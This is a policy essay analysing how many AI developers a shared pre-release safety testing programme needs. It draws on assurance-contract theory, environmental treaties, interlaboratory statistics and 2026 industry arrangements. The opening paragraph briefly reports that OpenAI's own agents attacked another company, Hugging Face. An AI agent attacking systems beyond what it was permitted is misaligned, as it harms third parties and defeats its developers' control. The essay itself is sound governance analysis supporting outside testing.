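Some companies have slowed down without waiting for others. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited its own agents' attack on another firm, Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Another such attack would have hurt OpenAI directly, so it had a reason to act whatever its rivals did.

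In November Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from that month to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delays costly but said no particular security or safety risk had caused the six-week postponement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, put the rise at about 7%. However, index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so it is hard to tell how much the delay contributed. Outsiders also could not check the original training date. A company that sets its own delay can end it when it likes, which it could not do under shared terms.

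These cases suggest that developers will accept some burdens alone, especially when the danger comes from their own models. They don't show that a developer would let an outside body decide when it could release a model while its rivals were free to release theirs. There is some willingness to act jointly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). But they signed as individuals and did not commit their companies.

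### Refunds and bonuses

The agreement with a threshold of four is an assurance contract, a commitment under which contributions are returned if too few people contribute. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied such arrangements in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984). In their model, each person gives either a fixed amount or nothing, and the project goes ahead only if enough people give. They compared outcomes with and without a refund.

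The six-developer example shows why the refund matters. Suppose the developers can't talk to each other and each signs with the same probability. This is stable only if signing and refusing are equally good on average. With a refund, a developer that signs gains 1 compared with staying out if exactly three others sign, loses 2 if four or five do, and is no better or worse off if fewer than three do. Signing and refusing are then equally good when each developer has about a 46% chance of signing, and the programme starts about 27% of the time.

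Without a refund, a developer that signed would lose 3 whenever fewer than three others did. Signing would then be a bad bet however likely the others were to sign, so nobody would sign. Developers could still succeed by agreeing in advance which four would join, but if one withdrew unexpectedly, the other three would each lose 3.

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman reached a more hopeful result in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). In their model, people choose how much to give, and everyone gets their money back if the total is too small to pay for the project. They showed that the group will pay for a project worth more to its members than it costs. However, the result rules out some outcomes in which people give too little because they expect failure. It also assumes that everyone knows how much the project is worth to everyone else, which AI developers don't. A company can't easily tell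 whether a three-week delay would make its rival lose a little revenue or a major customer.

A refund makes it safe to sign, but gives developers no reason to sign if they all expect too few others to join. Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser offers a refund bonus, an extra payment to those who pledged if the threshold is not reached. Suppose a sponsor promises each signatory 0.5 in that case. If fewer than three others sign, a developer gets 0.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. If exactly three others sign, its signature starts the programme and it gains 1. The six developers therefore can't get stuck with everyone refusing.

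But the bonus doesn't change the choice once four others have signed. A fifth developer would still get 2 by joining and 4 by staying out, so developers still want to be among those left out. If they again decide independently, the bonus raises the chance that the programme starts from about 27% to about 46%. The bonus makes signing the better choice whatever the others do, which is what Tabarrok meant by a "dominant" contract, only if the threshold is six. A developer then gains 3 if all the others sign and 0.5 if any of them refuses, but gets nothing if it refuses itself.

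The bonus should be smaller than what each member gains from success, which is 1 in the programme with a threshold of four. If the bonus were 1.5, the first three signatories would gain more from failure and might try to discourage a fourth. A bonus of 0.5 avoids this, and the sponsor would pay at most 1.5 in total, if the programme failed with three signatories.

In theory, any bonus is enough to persuade a company to pledge, because pledging costs it nothing. In practice, the company would spend time on legal review and negotiation and might face criticism from investors, so the bonus would have to at least make up for these. Economists have tested refunds and bonuses in laboratory experiments, but no AI testing programme appears to have offered a bonus.

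### Conditions on rivals in developers' own policies

Some developers already make parts of their safety policies depend on what rivals do. Those parts mostly concern safeguards and pauses in development, which can cost much more than a test. They show how the companies think about rivals, but not what the companies would ask for before joining a testing programme.

Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards have much less value to society unless other developers apply them too. For example, one company can spend heavily to protect a model from theft, but this achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a careless rival. DeepMind recommended such safeguards for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. METR listed version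 3.0 of the framework in December 2025, so the wording may have changed.

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, OpenAI set its own requirements but said it might adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

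Critics objected to the clause (Fortune, 2025). A single careless rival is enough to trigger it, so under a similar clause in an agreement among six developers, one developer leaving could loosen the duties of the other five. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can go, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause may also change soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version yet.

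Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

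In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; the latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026), Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. On this account, a lone pause could make the world less safe, whereas in the six-developer example even a lone member's participation gives everyone a benefit of 1. The argument is weaker for testing, because a developer that takes three extra weeks over a release is unlikely to fall far behind.

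Anthropic now separates what it plans to do anyway from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
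- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

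The commitment to match all competitors is close to a participation threshold that requires every developer. Suppose five of six developers had highly capable models with strong protections and the sixth had one without them. Anthropic, as one of the five, would have no duty to delay under this commitment, or under the commitment for a clear leader, because it would not be alone in the lead. Neither commitment covers close competition with one careless rival, where a firm promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

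The change may have done less harm than it seems. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from rivals' models, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made later coordination between laboratories harder. This objection is most serious if developers face an assurance problem, because a lack of trust is then what keeps them from cooperating.

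Making safety commitments depend on what rivals do can also weaken standards gradually. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' policies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let the industry lower its standards over time. If one developer relaxes a safeguard, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both, without any of them appearing much riskier than the others. A testing agreement with a participation threshold can avoid this if it fixes the tests in advance and makes only the duty to take them depend on who else has joined.

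Another weakness of requiring every rival to act is that a developer can agree without expecting to have to act itself. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to the blog Tech Trenches. In June 2026 the blog's author called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would never slow down. In the six-developer example, a developer that is sure someone will refuse can sign an agreement with a threshold of six without expecting to pay its 3. Its signature is then weak evidence that it would accept the tests. Signing an agreement with a threshold of four is stronger evidence, at least when three others have already signed, because the developer then has to pay its 3.

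## How many developers are enough?

The six-developer example used a threshold of four because four is the smallest group whose members benefit overall. A real programme may need more members to make its tests likely to find the flaws they look for, to keep its published averages from revealing one company's results, and to pay the evaluator. Organisers can work out a minimum for each of these purposes and take the largest. But a higher threshold also makes it easier for one or two developers to stop the programme, so the largest number isn't always the best choice.

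### Enough for members to gain

If joining costs c and each member adds b to everyone's benefit, members gain only if there are more than c/b of them. In the example, c is 3 and b is 1, so at least four developers must join.

The minimum is sensitive to both estimates. If longer launch delays raised the cost to 4.5, the programme would need at least five members. If the tests were only half as useful, so that b was 0.5 and c still 3, it would need seven, but only six developers exist. No threshold would make the programme work in that case, and the organisers would have to reduce the cost of the tests or make them more useful.

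Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which agreements can survive without an outside authority to enforce them. Such an agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. Barrett used two models, one in which the number of members and the terms are settled together and another in which countries deal with each other repeatedly. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

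The six-developer example helps explain why. Four members produce a total gain of 12, out of a possible 18. If there were 60 developers with the same costs and benefits, four members would still be enough to make joining worthwhile, and a fifth developer would prefer to stay out. The total gain would then be 228 out of a possible 3,420, or about 7%. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so Barrett's pessimism applies less strongly to them.

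Four members might stay together even without a written threshold, if each believed that the other three would stop testing once it left. But three members exactly break even, so they might carry on. A developer that expected them to carry on would leave and gain 3 instead of 1. A written threshold establishes in advance that the other three would stop, provided they would honour it.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that expect to be tempted to free-ride would accept a rule that constrains them. In their model, the countries themselves choose the minimum number of participants. Only some countries join the resulting treaty, and the minimum they chose keeps the treaty stable.

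The threshold developers would choose depends on whether they know who will be left out. If each developer thought it was as likely as the others to be left out, it would expect an average gain of 2 with a threshold of four, 2.5 with five and 3 with six, so all of them would choose six. But a developer that was sure of staying out would get 4 with a threshold of four and only 3 with six, so it would argue for the lower threshold. It is therefore better to agree on the threshold before developers know who will be left out. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) studies a related game in which the players vote on the threshold.

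### Enough to find a shared flaw

Suppose two of the six developers' models share a flaw, nobody knows which two, and the test always finds the flaw in a model that has it. If the evaluator tests three models, it misses the flaw only when both flawed models are among the three it leaves out. The chance of this is 3/6 × 2/5, or 20%, so it finds the flaw 80% of the time. If it tests four, the chance of a miss falls to 2/6 × 1/5, or about 7%, so it finds the flaw about 93% of the time.

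If d of N developers have the flaw, testing one model from each of k randomly chosen developers finds it at least once with probability 1 − C(N − d, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Models tested | Chance of finding the flaw in at least one model | Chance of finding it in both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 7% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 93% | 40% |
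| 5 | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Organisers who want at least a 90% chance of finding the flaw need four developers. Even with five, they have only a two-thirds chance of learning that two developers share it. However, once the evaluator has found an attack that works on one model, it can try that attack on any other model already on sale. The last column therefore matters mainly for unreleased models.

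The number needed also depends on how common the flaw is. If three of the six models have it, testing three gives a 95% chance of finding it. If only one has it, testing five gives an 83% chance.

Testing thoroughly can matter more than adding another developer. Suppose a hurried test finds the flaw in only 70% of the models that have it. Testing four models then succeeds about 74% of the time, which is worse than testing three models perfectly. An evaluator with a small staff might do better to start with three developers and test their models properly.

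All these figures assume that the developers who join are a random selection. If careless developers are more likely to stay out, the flaws will be concentrated in the models nobody tests, and the real chance of finding them will be lower.

### Enough testers for a reliable measurement

Measurement scientists have explicit minimums for a related problem. In an interlaboratory study, several laboratories test samples of the same material by the same method to learn how much the result depends on who does the testing. *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (2023), a standard from the American organisation ASTM, recommends 30 or more laboratories. It requires acceptable results from at least six for any final statement of precision, and advises starting with at least eight because some drop out or produce unusable results.

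Chemists have a similar rule for studies that test an analytical method in several laboratories. Representatives of 27 organisations agreed a common protocol, which OIV's *Validation protocol of analytical methods* (2000) adopts for testing wine. It requires at least eight laboratories. A study may use as few as five, but only when eight are impossible to find, for instance because the instruments are very expensive.

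Two or three laboratories give almost no information about how much results vary between laboratories. With two, there is only one difference to measure, and it could be large or small by chance. Murphy (2016) gives 95% confidence ranges for the standard deviation between laboratories, which measures how far their results typically spread. With six laboratories, the true value lies between 62% and 245% of the estimate. With 30, the range narrows to between 80% and 134%.

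The same calculation gives a range of 52% to 628% of the estimate for three laboratories and 45% to 3,190% for two. It assumes that results follow a bell curve, and multiplies the estimate by √((p − 1)/χ²), where p is the number of laboratories and χ² is the upper or lower 2.5% point of the chi-square distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If three laboratories measure how often an attack works on the same model and their results have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

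Organisers don't have to discard the results of a small study. A separate standard, ASTM's *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine Precision Estimates for a Test Method* (2023), covers studies with fewer than six available laboratories. It accepts as few as three but warns that small numbers "seriously reduce the value" of the estimates. AAFCO's *All Labs and All Methods Report* (2013), from an American programme that checks animal-feed laboratories, uses the programme's usual statistics only when at least six laboratories have reported. With fewer, it gives scores for information only. A shared evaluation programme could likewise publish early results with a clear warning about how uncertain they are.

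These minimums count laboratories, so in AI testing they apply to the testers. If one tester evaluates every model, only adding more testers, not more developers, can show how much the scores depend on that tester's methods. In reciprocal testing, developers test each other's models, so they are also the laboratories. Six outside testers for every model would then require seven developers, or six if each developer's test of its own model counted. There may not be enough frontier developers for this, although government institutes and nonprofits could serve as some of the testers.

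When a report estimates how much models vary across the industry, the developers are the sample. A small number of developers is less of a problem if the industry itself is small. The chemists' protocol has a special rule for a study that includes every available laboratory, which is to divide by the number of laboratories, n, instead of the usual n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 corrects for using a sample to estimate the variation in a larger population, and in such a study there is no larger population. A programme that tested all six frontier developers would likewise describe the whole industry, apart from errors in the tests. Under the protocol, laboratories that join later should also show that they can perform as well as the original ones, and a testing programme could ask the same of a seventh developer.

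### Enough to hide each company's result

If up to t developers might share their results to work out another developer's, the programme needs at least t + 2 developers. The published average then still combines at least two results that the colluding developers don't know. For example, if two developers might collude, the programme needs at least four.

Even five developers are too few if one of them dominates the average. Suppose an evaluator weights five developers' failure rates by their numbers of users, and one developer has 80% of the users. Its models fail 8% of the time and the others' fail 2%, so the published average is 6.8%. A reader who knows the weights and assumes that no developer's rate is above 10% can work out that the large developer's is between 6% and 8.5%. If all five counted equally, the average would be 3.2%, and the same reader could not narrow the range for any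 one developer.

In 1996 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge health care providers for taking part in a survey of prices or wages if at least five providers contributed to each published statistic and none accounted for more than 25% of it. A third party also had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's figures.

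The authorities wanted to prevent competitors from using surveys to coordinate prices, not to spare them embarrassment. But the law firm Foley & Lardner says the rule was influential well beyond health care, and that the Justice Department withdrew it on 3 February 2023. The department called the old statements "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, links the change partly to the greater use of algorithms and of techniques for identifying the companies behind anonymous data. JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* reports that the Federal Trade Commission later withdrew the statements too. Five contributors with a 25% limit is still a sensible starting point for protecting developers' results, but it no longer offers the legal protection it once did.

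The evaluator also has to be careful when membership changes, because a new average can reveal one developer's result. Suppose four developers have an average failure rate of 5%, and the average rises to 6% when a fifth joins. If the other four results are unchanged, anyone can calculate that the newcomer's rate is 5 × 6% − 4 × 5%, or 10%. The evaluator can avoid this by retesting everyone before it publishes a new average.

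### Enough to pay for the tests

If developers share the bill equally, the programme needs at least F/(L − v) of them, where F is the cost of preparation, v is the cost of testing each model and L is the most that each developer will pay. With the earlier figures of F = 10 million, v = 1 million and L = 3 million, the minimum is five developers.

A small change in what each developer will pay can greatly change how many developers the programme needs. If each will pay at most 2.5 million, it needs seven. If a government or foundation pays half the preparation costs, three are enough at the original limit.

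The companies also don't have to pay equal amounts. Two developers willing to spend 6 million each could cover all the preparation costs and their own tests. They might do this to get the programme started, but the evaluator would then depend heavily on two of the companies it was testing. If money is the obstacle, it is usually better to look for a sponsor before raising the threshold.

### Combining the four minimums

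The table gives the minimum for each purpose in the six-developer example.

| Purpose | Condition on the number of members, k | Assumptions | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members gain | k > c/b | Joining costs 3; each member adds 1 | 4 |
| Tests find a shared flaw | 1 − C(N − d, k)/C(N, k) ≥ target | Two of six models have the flaw; target of 90% | 4 |
| Averages hide individual results | k ≥ t + 2 | Up to three members might share results | 5 |
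| Developers can cover the costs | k ≥ F/(L − v) | Costs of 10 million and 1 million; limit of 3 million | 5 |

If the programme has to satisfy all four conditions from the start, it needs five developers, the largest of the four minimums. The same five developers can satisfy every condition at once, so it would make no sense to add the minimums or average them.

A programme often doesn't have to meet every minimum at the start. With a sponsor, this programme could start testing with four developers and withhold its averages until a fifth joined.

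The largest minimum can also be too low when members pay a fee, because the fee adds to what a developer loses by joining. Suppose members share a bill of 6, in the example's units. With four members, each pays 1.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off, although it would have gained 1 without the fee. With five, each pays 1.2 and gains 0.8. Organisers who charge a fee should therefore include it in what a developer loses by joining before they work out how many members would gain.

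### Higher thresholds make it easier to block the programme

If the programme needs four of the six developers, it fails when three refuse. If it needs five, two refusals are enough to make it fail, and if it needs all six, one refusal is enough.

The minimum number of developers can greatly affect a programme's chance of starting. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of finding the terms acceptable, and just enough of the willing developers then sign to reach the minimum.

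| Threshold | Chance that the programme starts | Total gain if it starts | Average total gain, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 66% | 15 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 26% | 18 | 4.7 |

Requiring all six developers to join gives the best programme if they all accept, but it is also the threshold least likely to be met. A threshold of four is the best choice if each developer's chance of accepting is below about 84%, five is best between about 84% and 97%, and six is best only above that.

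This calculation probably exaggerates the difference between the thresholds. Developers may share an objection, such as a legal risk that affects all of them, in which case most will accept or most will refuse. Developers can also be more willing to join when the threshold is higher, because under a threshold of six nobody can benefit without joining. Even so, if the American government's testing agreements with five developers had depended on Meta signing too, the government might have had no agreements.

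Even a developer that doesn't oppose a programme can use its veto to win concessions. Suppose the threshold is six developers and five have signed. The last signature is worth 3 to each of the five, or 15 in total, so the remaining developer can ask for a lot in return. It might demand that the evaluator cut its three-week test to one week, and the others might accept because a weak programme is better than none. If the threshold were four and two other developers were willing to join, the organisers could sign one of them instead.

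ASTM advises starting with eight laboratories when six are essential, which leaves the same margin of two. A testing programme needs this margin for bargaining as well as for drop-outs. Four is a better threshold for starting this programme than five or six if somebody else pays for the preparation, unless the organisers have strong evidence that nearly everyone will sign.

### Choosing a number without knowing the costs

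Organisers won't know how much a delay or an embarrassing result would hurt each company. If they set the minimum number of developers too low, developers that understand the harm to themselves will refuse to join, and others may join, find that they are worse off, and leave. If they set it too high, they may never learn that a smaller programme would have worked.

The organisers could avoid guessing by asking each developer, in confidence, how many members it would need, including itself. Suppose joining would cost the six developers 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5.5 and 7, and each member still adds 1 to everyone's benefit. Honest answers would be two, three, four, four, six and "never". The organisers then look for the largest group whose members would all be satisfied. The first four developers would be satisfied with a group of four. The fifth wants six members, which is impossible because the last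 developer refuses to join. So the programme starts with four members, who each gain between 0.5 and 2.5.

Developers could still exaggerate the number they need in the hope of staying outside while others pay. But a developer can't be sure the programme will run without it. If the developer that truly needs two claimed to need five, there would be no satisfied group left, and it would lose its gain of 2.5.

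Organisers can also use staged thresholds, so that the duties grow as more developers join. Two developers might begin by testing each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The evaluator could test unreleased models once four have joined, and publish pooled results once five have. This lets willing developers start without taking on the most demanding duties alone.

A small first stage can also reveal mistakes with little effort. ASTM recommends a pilot run with one or two materials before a full study, to check that the instructions are clear and let inexperienced laboratories practise. It warns that many studies were "essentially worthless" because participants were unfamiliar with the method. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's models in software built for Claude.

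But a successful first stage can make the next one less attractive. Suppose four developers already share light tests, which cost each member 1 and give everyone 0.6 per member. Each gains 1.4. Under the full tests, each would gain only 1, so they have no reason to move on, even though they would have chosen the full tests over no programme. Compared with the light tests, the full tests give everyone another 0.4 per member and cost each member another 2, so members prefer them only when the programme has more than five members. If the light tests instead cost 0.5 and gave 0.3 per member, four members would each gain 0.7 from them and would still prefer the full tests. Organisers should therefore set the threshold for each stage by comparing that stage with the one before it, not with having no programme.

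A programme could also lower its threshold over time, for instance by requiring all six developers by March and accepting four in September if that fails. The lower threshold saves the programme if one developer refuses outright, but it can also encourage developers to refuse. A developer that expected to be one of the two left out in September would gain 4 by waiting, compared with 3 if everyone signed in March. A developer that thought all six were equally likely to be left out would expect only 2 from waiting, so it would sign in March. Organisers could try to remove the temptation to wait by insisting that they would never accept fewer than six, but developers might not believe them, because once March had passed, a programme of four would still be better for everyone than none.

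## Which developers have to be among them?

Under a rule that requires any four developers, each developer counts equally, though their models may differ greatly in capability. Suppose one of the six developers is well ahead of the others. Testing its model is worth 3 to every developer, because dangerous new abilities will probably appear in it first, while testing any other model is worth only 0.6. The six tests together are still worth 6, and joining still costs each member 3.

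A threshold of four would allow a programme that leaves its members worse off and block one that would benefit them. Four of the smaller developers would meet the threshold, but each would gain 2.4 and lose 3. If the fifth smaller developer joined, they would only break even. The leader and any one of the others would each come out 0.6 ahead in a programme of two, but that is too few members to meet the threshold.

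The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but a membership count alone isn't enough to tell whether any member trains a leading model.

A simple count of developers still suits some purposes. Organisers looking for flaws that many models share need varied models more than powerful ones, and a published average can keep individual results confidential however capable the contributors are.

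### Naming the developers

An agreement can name the developers it needs, for instance "any four, including A and B". The founders choose the names, so nobody has to measure anything. But each named developer can stop the programme on its own, so it can demand concessions just as the last developer could under a threshold of six.

Founders can also abuse the choice of names. A company that doesn't want outsiders to test its models could insist that the programme require a rival it expects to refuse, and then sign, expecting that the programme will never start.

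Lists of names also go out of date. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* set out safety promises from seven companies in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a new accord at the White House in September 2026, along with xAI and Nvidia. The list changed again within ten weeks. xAI had signed in September, but CNA names SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, among the companies that met officials in December.

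An agreement can avoid this problem by identifying the required developers by their position in the field instead of by name. For example, it could require the developers of at least three of the four highest-scoring models to take part, but someone would then have to rank the models and repeat the ranking every six months.

### Measuring a share

Another option is to require members to make up a minimum share of the industry. This works only for quantities that can be added across developers, such as computing power. If two developers each use 20% of the industry's computing power for training, together they use 40%. Capability can't be added this way, because five models that can't carry out a serious cyberattack aren't equivalent to one that can. A rule based on capability should therefore use either a model's rank or its distance from the best score.

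The American government already has to judge capability in this way for the voluntary review framework it finalised in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the benchmarks may be classified. Secret benchmarks make it harder for developers to train a model for the test. But developers couldn't check a secret ranking, so it would be a poor basis for a promise that depends on who else has joined.

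A developer that wants a lower rank can keep its best model for internal use and release a weaker one. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI often left out such internal use. A ranking that included unreleased models would need help from every developer, including those that had refused to join. Capability rankings also go out of date quickly, because a single release can change the order.

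Compute shares probably change more slowly, because large data centres take a long time to build. But developers usually know their own figures far better than anyone else. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it relies on developers to notify the authorities. A developer could understate its total by leaving out failed runs or later stages of training. It could also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on some abilities with much less compute. As training methods improve, the same compute produces a more capable model.

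Suppose the six developers use 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the industry's compute. A developer with a share of s can block the programme if the required share is above 1 − s, because the others can't reach it on their own. The largest developer can therefore block the programme at any threshold above 60%, and the second largest at any threshold above 80%. A 75% threshold gives the largest developer a veto even if the rules don't name it.

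Calculating a share also requires a total for the whole industry, and outsiders have no duty to reveal their part of it. Suppose the members use 80 units of compute, one outsider uses 5, and the other uses between 15 and 30. The members' share could be anything from about 70% to 80%, so nobody can tell whether they have reached 75%. If the second outsider's use grows from 15 to 30, the members' share falls below 75% even though none of them has left.

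A share of users indicates how many people the tested models reach. Companies count their own users and can inflate the number by including anyone who opened an app once. Many people use a model through another company's product, or run a downloaded copy whose use the developer can't see. User shares may change slowly, but a dangerous model still inside the laboratory has no public users. A user threshold would therefore suit tests for everyday problems such as sycophancy better than tests for dangerous new abilities.

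### Requiring both a number and a share

A double condition sets a minimum number of developers and a minimum share of compute, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did with countries and their emissions. Organisers might require at least four developers and at least 75% of the compute. With the shares above, seven of the 15 possible groups of four qualify, and all seven include the largest developer. The three largest developers reach 75% on their own, but they still need a fourth to join.

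Adding the minimum number doesn't make the compute figures more reliable or current, and it leaves the leader's veto in place. Lowering the share to 60% would remove the veto, because the five smaller developers could then start without the leader. But in the opening example, those five would only break even.

A developer may also care mainly about whether one close rival joins, which a minimum number or share of developers can't guarantee. Organisers could instead let each developer state its own condition in confidence. Suppose A will join if B does, B will join if A and at least one other developer do, C will join if A does, D will join if E does, and E refuses. The organisers start with the four that might join, remove any whose condition isn't met, and repeat until nobody else drops out. D drops out because E has refused, while A, B and C remain because their conditions are met. This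 method finds the largest group that works, provided that an extra member never makes another developer less willing to join.

### Three arrangements from 2026

None of the three main arrangements that AI companies joined or planned in late 2026 appears to have a published participation threshold.

| Arrangement | Companies taking part | Notable absentees | What the companies promise or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
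| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta and many open-model developers, at least in the first round | Common standards for tests before release, incident reports and auditors |
| White House Accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee |
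| Paris call, November | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Chinese developers | Disclosure of risks, some independent evaluation and ways to shut models down |

The Paris call has the most companies of the three, with ten, but Google and Meta are not among them. The ten include Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are in all three.

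The idea for SAFA came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

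By late September the working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, though it had not approached all of them. Some members doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough resources for increasingly complex tests, and wanted to add more. SAFA's enforcement powers were also unclear. As of December 2026 the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

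According to 李, SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. This would keep its coverage more current than a fixed list of names, but it would also let the founders influence which of their rivals had to take the tests. The founders could avoid this conflict of interest by having an independent evaluator set the benchmarks and publish the level that counts as "frontier".

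The White House accord of 29 September includes more of the leading American developers, perhaps because it demands less of them. Zuckerberg signed it, although he had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The signatories promise to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and assistance with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the reports. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties, supervising agency or named auditors, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

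The accord also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors with six different methods, and readers could not compare the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the four promises don't go much further than what leading developers had already committed to, and the companies' agreement to meet regularly and develop safety standards has more potential.

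In December the companies agreed on dates for carrying out parts of the accord. By 31 December 2026 each is to have its internal team and external auditor, and to announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, a weaker promise than the others. CNA mentions nothing that would release the other five companies if one missed a date. Without such a term, the accord can survive a single defector, but a company worried about its rivals has no guarantee that they will act.

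The number of signatories to the Paris call is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI without explanation. The discrepancy doesn't matter much for a general declaration, but if duties began only once ten companies had signed, nobody could be sure whether the duties applied.

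The developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign this without accepting any new test.

The declaration goes further than the accord in one part, where the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of materials such as testing methods and results. If they do, outsiders could compare models more easily. But the call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

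### Should a few leading developers start without the rest?

A small group can agree on terms faster than a large one, and if its members have the most capable models, it can cover much of the danger from the start. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the largest AI companies as "hostages of one another", because one company's accident could damage them all. It gives the example of the American nuclear industry, which set up its own safety institute in December 1979, the same year as the Three Mile Island accident. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. The example is good evidence that competitors can act quickly after a shock, but weaker evidence for letting a few of them act without the rest, since the article describes the institute as the work of the whole industry.

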